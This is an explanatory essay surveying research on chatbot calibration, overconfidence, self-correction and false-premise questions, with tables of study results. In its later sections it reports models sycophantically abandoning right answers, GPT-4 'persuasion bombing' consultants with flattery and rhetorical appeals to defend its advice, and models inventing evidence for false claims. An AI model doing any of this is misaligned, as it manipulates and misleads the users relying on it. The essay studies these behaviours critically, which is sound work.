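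*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research suggesting that training on human preferences has a similar effect, teaching the model to neglect alternatives that might be correct. It also cites evidence that the automatic graders used in such training favour confident responses whether or not they are right.

Their own experiment measured the damage in six models whose developers had published both the base and post-trained versions. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 billion to 70 billion weights. Each answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and the researchers read its confidence directly from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D.

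Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Putting the question in the usual chat format, with markers for who is speaking, added another 2.7 points of ECE. Together, these changes raised average ECE from about 6 points to 22. The increase ranged from about 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 for the smaller Gemma. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Post-training as developers have commonly done it harms calibration, but the harm isn't inevitable, since the models with good results on ConfidenceBench have been through post-training too.

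### More confidence in its own answers

Chat software labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, and a researcher can put any text under either label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of a question's four options once as the assistant's answer and once as the user's, and each time asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

The models expressed more confidence in the same answer when it was labeled as the assistant's. The average difference was 15.8 points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 points when the model chose a rating on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The effect was tiny in some cases; with percentages, it was only 1.5 points for the larger Llama model, compared with 35.4 for the larger Qwen model.

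Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% with the assistant's label, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% with the user's label. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that confident errors persist partly because developers train and grade each answer separately. A grader who looks at one answer at a time wouldn't notice that a model had given 80% confidence to each of four incompatible options.

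GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three methods. Part of the gap may come from wording, since the prompts for percentages referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, but wording alone is unlikely to explain an average of 18 points.

The models were more confident in their own answers than in the user's, although sycophancy might have been expected to have the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They recommend presenting the chatbot's answer as if the user had supplied it, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average. A user can do this by opening a new chat, pasting in the question and the answer, and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This mainly reduces excess confidence and may not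 do much to separate right answers from wrong ones, because in these models confidence had little to do with whether an option was correct.

### Estimates after a bad result

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and two colleagues. They asked people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict American football results and Oscar winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both the people and the chatbots estimated their score for the whole task, once beforehand and again afterwards.

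Both people and chatbots started out overconfident. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. The chatbots didn't make this correction, and some became more overconfident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

A person estimating their score afterwards can remember struggling with a sketch, but a chatbot has mainly its own answers to judge from, and those read just as fluently when they are wrong. Models also place extra confidence in text labelled as their own, which would inflate the estimate further. Neither explanation has been tested on these tasks, and Oppenheimer notes that nobody yet knows how the models arrive at their estimates.

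The researchers collected the data over two years, using successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (earlier called Bard) and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. Using several versions makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but all are now old. Gemini's failure on sketches is weak evidence about current models, which read images far better. The researchers also chose tasks that were difficult to judge. Oppenheimer said that if he had asked for the population of London, the chatbot would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

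### Other ways to get a signal

The simplest way to gauge a chatbot's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers also use *P(True)*, the probability that a model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether a given answer is correct. A third method, repeated sampling, is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 99 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. For P(True), they asked the model to give the probability as a number in a second request, because companies often don't reveal token probabilities. For repeated sampling, they asked each question three more times.

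They used *AUROC* to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.956 |
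| P(True), reported afterwards | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Agreement among three more answers | 0.790 | 0.765 |

Agreement between a model's answers did worst because a model can make the same mistake every time. It is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, although disagreement is still a good reason for doubt. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. The same happened with two of Sonnet 5's eight errors.

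Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these values are uncertain, and the study can't settle whether a stated percentage is better than P(True). Its findings about wording are more useful in practice. When the researchers kept the answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. The difference between 80% and 85% is therefore too small for a user to rely on.

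Meyer and colleagues also found that errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. The key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's correct answer was eight. Fixing such mistakes raised measured accuracy by three or four points.

Longer answers were harder to judge. DeepSeek Flash made 100 claims about people's lives and gave its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, but a reader who saw "83%" beside a false date of birth would probably not check the date.

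#### Signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, even when better information exists inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, also on TriviaQA. Gemma gave close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli also fitted a simple statistical model to the numbers passing between Gemma's layers, and that model's predictions reached an AUROC of up to 0.837.

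Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but the measure is based on how many of the ten answers were *correct*, which requires the answer key. A user can count only how many agree. On 36.5% of the 2,000 questions used for training, the model was wrong all ten times, so asking again would not have produced the right answer.

Cacioli then trained the model to state the confidence implied by its ten samples. The version registered in advance failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509. It used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the examples taught the model to state high confidence. A later version that included the other questions reached 0.774. But the model then always stated about 5% or 95%, and its answers at 95% were right only 77% of the time. Its accuracy was also 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. Cacioli made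 the change after seeing the first result, so other researchers need to repeat the later experiment.

#### Training a model to state its doubts

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) achieved a larger improvement in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. During post-training, they gave the model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier penalty, which is (1 − *p*)² for a right answer at stated confidence *p* and *p*² for a wrong one. The model therefore scores highest on average by answering as well as it can and stating its real chance of being right.

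Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, so the improvement came almost entirely from better confidence figures. Across five sets of factual questions, the untrained model stated more than 50% confidence in 88.5% of its wrong answers. That share fell to 39.7% with P(True) and to 3.2% with the new training.

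Guo and colleagues also used the model's stated confidence to decide when it should search for evidence. The model got 25.9% of the questions right without searching and 28.4% when it searched every time. The trained model searched when its confidence was low, which was on about half the questions, and got 41.6% right overall. On TriviaQA, searching every time lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 43.0%.

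In another version, the model was trained to write an uncertainty marker partway through its reasoning, before it settled on an answer. Combined with a check on the model's internal activity, the marker triggered a search for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training.

A model can also learn to predict, before attempting an answer, whether it will succeed. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that small open models overestimated what they could solve and that changing the prompt didn't reliably fix this. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. One Qwen3 model's prediction score on maths problems, which weights solvable and unsolvable problems equally, rose from 0.51 to 0.80 out of 1. Using agreement among five full answers to predict success scored 0.78 but took much more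 computation. The model kept its ability to solve the problems after reinforcement learning, whereas training it only on the labels "solve" and "delegate" destroyed most of that ability.

These methods are not all open to the passenger.

| Method | Can an ordinary user apply it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | Yes | Nearly worthless in some models |
| Ask afterwards whether the answer is true | Yes, though the exact token probability is usually hidden | Depends on the wording and the model |
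| Paste the answer into a new chat as the user's own | Yes | May lower confidence in right answers too |
| Ask again in new chats | Yes | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Read the model's internal activity | No | Requires access to the weights |
| Train the model to state its uncertainty | No, only developers can | Users can't easily tell whether a company has done it well |

### The same question every day

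Full Fact's first benchmark report, which tested chatbots on 22 questions over ten weeks, is in effect a large repeated-sampling study. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* says the test covered five models, so the full schedule comes to about 7,700 answers. The charity's team graded the answers by hand against its own.

It used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and cites good sources, and timeliness includes whether it recognises that its information may be out of date. Consistency covers its answers to the same question when asked on different days or in different words.

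None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but there were a handful of clear failures of consistency. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer. The report's title, "Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday", describes this problem. A person who asks on Sunday gets one confident answer and has no way of knowing that the answer will be different on Monday.

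Outdated figures and rules applied to the wrong part of the UK are more common faults, but they are harder to detect by asking again because a chatbot may repeat them every day. Twenty-two questions about British public life are too few to give a general error rate, but asking them every day reveals changes in the answers that a single round of testing would miss.

### Do models know anything about their own reliability?

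For some models, stated confidence has almost no connection to whether the answer is right, as some critics claim of chatbots in general. Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence was near the maximum on almost everything, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were worse than using the same figure for every answer.

Stated confidence can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in some language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 both stated clearly higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Even in Gemma 3 4B, the internal activity carried information that the stated percentage left out. Guo and colleagues found that their training left the model's internal representations nearly unchanged, which suggests that the training brought out a signal the model already had.

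The models' stated confidence may only reflect how hard a question looks. Anyone can see that the fifth word of a chapter is difficult to recall, without knowing anything about the model being asked. ConfidenceBench can't rule this out, because its four kinds of question differ so much in difficulty. The TriviaQA results are harder to explain this way, since the questions are all of one general type, but trivia questions also vary in how obscure they look. The own-answer effect supports this explanation to some extent, because a pure estimate of whether an answer is true wouldn't depend on whom the answer was attributed to.

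It is therefore unsettled whether the models have real insight into themselves. Either way, the chatbot's stated confidence helps the passenger if it is lower when the chatbot is more likely to be wrong.

A low confidence figure will usually help a user more than a high one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot states at least 90% confidence on nine in ten of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. If 13% of its definite answers to specialist questions are wrong, then out of 1,000 answers, 870 are right and 130 are wrong. The chatbot states high confidence on 783 of the right answers and 65 of the wrong ones, so about 8% of its high-confidence answers are wrong. Of the other 152 answers, 65 are wrong, or about 43%.

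A stated confidence of 90% would reduce her estimated risk on the court deadline from 13% to 8%, which is still high if missing the deadline means losing the claim. A stated 60% would raise it to 43% and make looking up the deadline an easy decision. Cash similarly advises asking the chatbot how confident it is when the question matters, and taking low stated confidence seriously.

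## Asking a chatbot to check its own answer

If the chatbot states low confidence in the court deadline, the passenger's easiest next step is to ask it to check. Without outside information, the check depends on self-correction, in which the model must detect that something is wrong, find the error, and repair it. It can fail at any of these steps.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

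Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the steps of self-correction separately in three older models. Each model attempted 500 of the harder problems from a set of school maths questions. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions and asked whether each one was correct. In a separate test, Li asked the models to check each solution and fix any errors.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Flagged as wrong | Corrected |
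|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 flagged most of its errors but repaired few of them. Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it flagged, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model hasn't detected a mistake. The detection figures are hard to interpret, though, because Li used only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

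Finding the error may be the hardest step. In 2024 Tyen and colleagues found that models could repair an error if told where it was but couldn't find it themselves, as Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. Li's results fit this. When each model first had to name the faulty step and then received its own guess as a hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. A hint that points to the wrong step can be worse than none. (Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8.)

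*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result from this period, that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that some earlier reports of success had depended on the answer key. A program that has the right answers can ask for a revision only when the model is wrong, which an ordinary user can't do.

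The word "cannot" is now too strong, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct their own responses, and reasoning models do much of this before they reply. Stav and colleagues tested five more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without giving them outside help. When the results were pooled across the models, a second pass raised the scores on every test. How much it helped depended on the task and on how good the first answers were.

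### When a second pass does harm

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and is then asked to check its answers. If it corrects 25% of the 20 wrong answers but changes 5% of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, it gains 5 correct answers and loses 4, for a net gain of one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* the share of right answers spoiled, then

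change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

If a model corrects 25% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, it gains 7 right answers when it starts with 60 out of 100, but loses 2 when it starts with 90. It breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 83%. A more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so at the same correction rate it has to spoil a much smaller share of its right answers to benefit from checking.

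The table gives measured results, with the rates for the Claude and Gemini models calculated from the published figures.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no questions about a text | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 76% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
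| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 35% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 84% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, but one gained 25 points and the other lost one point. The large gain may be partly due to a poor first attempt. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a group of models, including the model that gained 25 points, on the same set of maths problems and found an average first-try accuracy of 86%.

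In the logic task, a model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula. This can be very hard, but an answer is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. None of the five models spoiled more than about 2% of all its answers on this task. Within a set of hard reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on those that were easier to verify, and little or no gain on tasks such as recommending a film. Checking a court deadline is more like checking a film recommendation than a logic answer, because nothing in the answer shows whether the date is right.

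Zhang's results are less encouraging overall. The study tested 29 open models, and a second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on yes/no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. On the yes/no questions, Zhang also tried five ways of asking for a revision, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while pushing the model harder to switch turned more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

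Models that already check their reasoning have less to gain from being asked again. Tie and colleagues found that extra correction methods barely changed the results of DeepSeek-V3, which has self-correction built in. Gemini 3 Pro's gain was similarly small, at one point. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, but higher first-try accuracy makes a large gain from asking again less likely.

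These figures assume that the second answer replaces the first, but the passenger can read both. Suppose the rates of 25% and 5% apply, and a specialist answer like the deadline has an 87% chance of being right, as estimated earlier. Always accepting the revision would lower her chance of having the right deadline by about one percentage point. But if the answer changes, the chance that the first one was right falls from 87% to 57% or less, which is a good reason to look the deadline up. If the answer stays the same, the chance rises only to about 89%.

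### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the user might ask for 1 + 1 and add that the answer is 3, or the "3" might appear in the model's reply as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the "3" in the user's message but not in its own reply has the knowledge it needs.

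Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's).

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the user made the error, but in only 28 when the error is in its own output, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths.

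Adding the word "Wait" after the false answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word has to be in the model's own output, so that the model continues from it. Typing "Wait" into an ordinary chat starts a new message, which is a different test.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples, which mostly show answers with no mistakes to correct. The typical example in several widely used collections contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", while in two collections written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure doesn't describe the leading models of 2026.

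It doesn't describe everyday errors either, because Tsui planted the mistakes. When Tsui moved errors that models had made on their own into the user's message, so that they appeared to come from someone else, the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Perhaps the models lacked the knowledge to recognize the errors.

Chen and colleagues extended the relabelling to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They put a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In the other versions, they also repeated the step word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only when the model named the wrong step and rejected it.

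Llama 3.3 70B never did so on maths problems when the step appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the step also appeared as a memory entry. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. At least one new label produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

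This method makes a model more likely to reject an error openly, which helps a reader follow the reasoning. Final answers didn't become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step. Repeating the step also drew attention to it. In a breakdown for one model, part of the increase in open rejections came from setting the claim apart and part came from the label. The method also needs someone to identify the wrong step beforehand.

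### Four ways to ask

People who want a chatbot to check an answer can choose between requests that give it very different material to work with.

| Request | What the model has to work with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | The same conversation and a hint of doubt | The model may give way or argue, whether or not it was right |
| "What is the evidence for and against this?" | The same conversation and, if it searches, new pages | The pages may be poor |
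| Review in a fresh session | The answer without the conversation that produced it | The review can miss most errors |
| Ask a different model | The question and a different set of weights | Both models may make the same error |

#### "Are you sure?"

A user who asks a chatbot to check its answer signals doubt but gives it no new facts. In the earlier FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that such challenges often made models change their answers and that accuracy often fell. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tried "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" on four leading models, using 200 reasoning and maths questions. Some models abandoned right answers while others kept them, and first-try accuracy didn't explain the difference. One likely cause of abandoning right answers is sycophancy, since raters may reward a polite change of mind even when the first answer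 was right.

Saadat and Nemzer's employer, TELUS Digital, also polled 1,000 American adults who use AI regularly. According to CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds*, 60% had challenged an AI answer with a question of this kind, but only 14% said the answer had changed. Of those who saw a change, 25% thought the new answer was more accurate and 8% thought it was worse. Most of the rest saw no difference or couldn't tell which answer was right. These are impressions, not measured accuracy, but they illustrate that a user who can't judge the first answer usually can't judge the second.

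Challenging a chatbot's answer can also make it defend that answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies when the consultants questioned its advice. GPT-4 first supported its recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised greater effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

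Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, of whom the 72 appear to be those who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. Both objections are fair, since newer models may respond differently, and GPT-4 could reasonably keep its recommendation if two brands were equally defensible. The study is still good evidence that challenging a chatbot can produce a longer and more elaborate defence without any new reason to believe the answer.

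An apology is also weak evidence that a model has understood its mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot admits an error and then makes another. Lee (2026) found something similar in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, which asked six models to match three short handwritten exam answers to their writers. After learning the correct matches, one model referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. The same model had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it saw the answers without any background.

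#### Asking for the evidence

Mike Caulfield ran a small test of "Are you sure?" in September 2025 and concluded that it was a bad follow-up. He recommends asking for evidence instead. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* describes how he pasted a social media post into Google's AI Mode. The post blamed Bowlero, which owns bowling alleys, for the decline of bowling leagues, and AI Mode largely restated its argument. When he asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?", the new answer covered both sides, including the company's case that leagues bring in too little money to keep many alleys open.

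The wording doesn't suggest which answer the user wants, so the chatbot should be less likely to give way or defend its earlier answer. It can also prompt the chatbot to search again. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Caulfield's examples, in which AI Mode usually identified a misattributed photo but sometimes accepted it as real. When asked for the evidence on each side, it began without taking a position, then concluded that the photo was not what people claimed.

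Caulfield reports that in more than a thousand tests, almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers, and that requests for evidence were the most useful for what he teaches. He ran the tests while working with Google on a course about AI Mode, and graded the answers with a program he built. The tests support the advice, but he gives no figures for the improvement, so they can't show how large the benefit is. They also can't show whether it extends to chatbots that don't search.

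Research on correction with outside sources supports this. Tie and colleagues tested a method called Reflexion, in which a model criticises its answer and tries again. On questions that require combining several facts, Reflexion lowered average accuracy by 11 points without outside tools and raised it by 7 with them. Methods that used outside sources also gave steadier results overall, but they weren't always better. Another method that relied only on the model's own criticism gained almost 5 points on the same questions.

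When a chatbot checks its answer against new pages, it no longer relies only on what it already had, which helps with facts such as court deadlines. But the check then depends on the quality of those pages. Many of the citations in the Bowlero answer were to Reddit, and Caulfield advises looking for better sources and tracing important figures when the stakes are higher.

#### Starting a fresh session

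A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, including any reasoning that might lead the model to repeat its mistake. It also removes the label marking the answer as the model's own, and such labels tend to raise stated confidence. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude wrote 30 items, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in four ways. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

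| Type of review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly worked better than reviewing a second time in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. Song's first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all the alternatives. Song later rechecked the records, found that this result came from the first of three runs, and excluded another run whose records couldn't be verified. The corrected results support using a new chat for a repeat review, but not the broader claim that a fresh session finds more errors.

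Every type of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a review that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none. Factual errors were the easiest to find. A review in a fresh session caught 48% of them, and a single review in the original session caught 50%. Some findings counted as false alarms may have described real faults that Song hadn't planted, so the F1 scores may understate how useful the reviews were.

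#### Asking a different model

Walsh reports that the consultant study's researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate "judge" models criticise the output. A separate model has no earlier answer to defend, and it helps most when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the original chatbot.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 13% of specialist questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.7% of questions (0.13 × 0.13). But if the second model repeated the first one's error 40% of the time (an invented figure), both would give the same wrong answer on 5.2% of questions. A user who looked things up only when the models disagreed would miss all of those errors.

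Lee's study shows how badly agreement can mislead. Each model had to match three exam answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. The table shows which writer the models chose for the teenager's answer when given no background information.

| Model | The 17-year-old (correct) | The 28-year-old | The 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
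| Claude Fable 5 | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 25 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 | 25 | 13 |

Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 come from different companies, but all three usually chose the 28-year-old. If a user asked any two of them and got the same answer, that answer would be wrong 91% to 96% of the time, assuming the sessions are independent. Asking Claude Fable 5 as well would usually have produced a different answer.

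Lee's three texts can't show how often models share errors in general, because there are so few and Lee chose them for the teenager's misleading style. But the result shows that models from different companies can rely on the same false clue. Two chatbots could give the passenger the same outdated court deadline if both learned it from the same old pages. Disagreement between them would be a good reason to check the deadline, but the passenger would still need to check the court's own rules if they agreed.

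## Questions that contain a falsehood

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer may miss an error that was already in the question, such as a passenger's false assumption that the airline owes her €400 after a storm.

False premises are common in the questions people ask. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be 8% or 20%. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a share of about a quarter in a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models in that study answered the questions with false premises just as fluently as the sound ones.

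### Why a chatbot builds on the premise

In most writing, an explanation follows a "why" question, because people who ask why something happened are usually right that it happened. A model that has learned this pattern tends to give a reason even when the event never happened. If 87% of questions have sound premises, this habit is useful for most questions but fails users on the other 13%.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, measured how much the form of a question affects whether models treat invented terms and names as real. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models treated the invented item as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. So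 the models often had enough information to doubt the item but didn't use it when the question assumed the item was real.

Post-training can strengthen the habit. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 preprint on medical misinformation, explains that developers train models to be honest and helpful. This training mostly changes a model's responses rather than its knowledge. The two aims conflict when a request assumes something false. A rater who doesn't know the rule about storms may well prefer a claim letter to a reply that there is nothing to claim, because the letter looks more helpful. Training on many such ratings produces sycophancy.

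### The more certain the user sounds

If sycophancy contributes, models should agree more often as the user sounds more convinced. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to the models in five ways:

1. a neutral question
2. a question that hints at a tentative belief
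3. a question that assumes the claim is true and usually mentions evidence for it
4. a request for an article supporting the claim
5. a demand for such an article, with citations.

The models agreed more often with each increase in the strength of the wording, for both true and false claims. With reasoning switched on, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest wording. The second range is harder to interpret because a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions without being misled, though the user still gets a persuasive article supporting a false claim.

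The table gives the percentage of claims that each of three models handled correctly, averaged over the five wordings. For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means its minimal setting.

| Model | True claims, reasoning off | True claims, reasoning on | False claims, reasoning off | False claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3 | 74.1 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
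| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Reasoning helped all three models with false claims, but Qwen 3 8B got worse on true ones, so some of its gain came from doubting all claims more. Reasoning also made neutral replies rarer, which hurts when the evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, handled 25.7% of mixed claims correctly without reasoning and only 7.9% with a medium amount of it. This may be why *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, found that training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

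Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. It then usually made small errors while collecting support for the claim and built on them in later steps. In 43% of the replies, the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article. The researchers suggest that a false fact gives a model less reason to reconsider than a wrong step in mathematics does.

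### Invented details in medical cases

A user can also pass on a falsehood without strongly believing it, by misreading a test result or copying a mistake from a letter. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested chatbots on fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Across 300 cases, the six chatbots elaborated on the invented detail 50% to 82% of the time, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025). One chatbot described "Casper-Lew Syndrome", which doesn't exist, as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

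The researchers then added a short caution to the prompt, which said the information might be inaccurate and told the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty. The error rate of ChatGPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from around 50% to less than 25%. The overall rate fell to about 45%, so the researchers' summary that the warning cut errors "nearly in half" fits ChatGPT-4o better than the group.

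These models are now old. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) provides a partial update. In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system or a way of measuring the skull. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 26.7% of the answers to those questions and in 1.8% of the answers to the rest.

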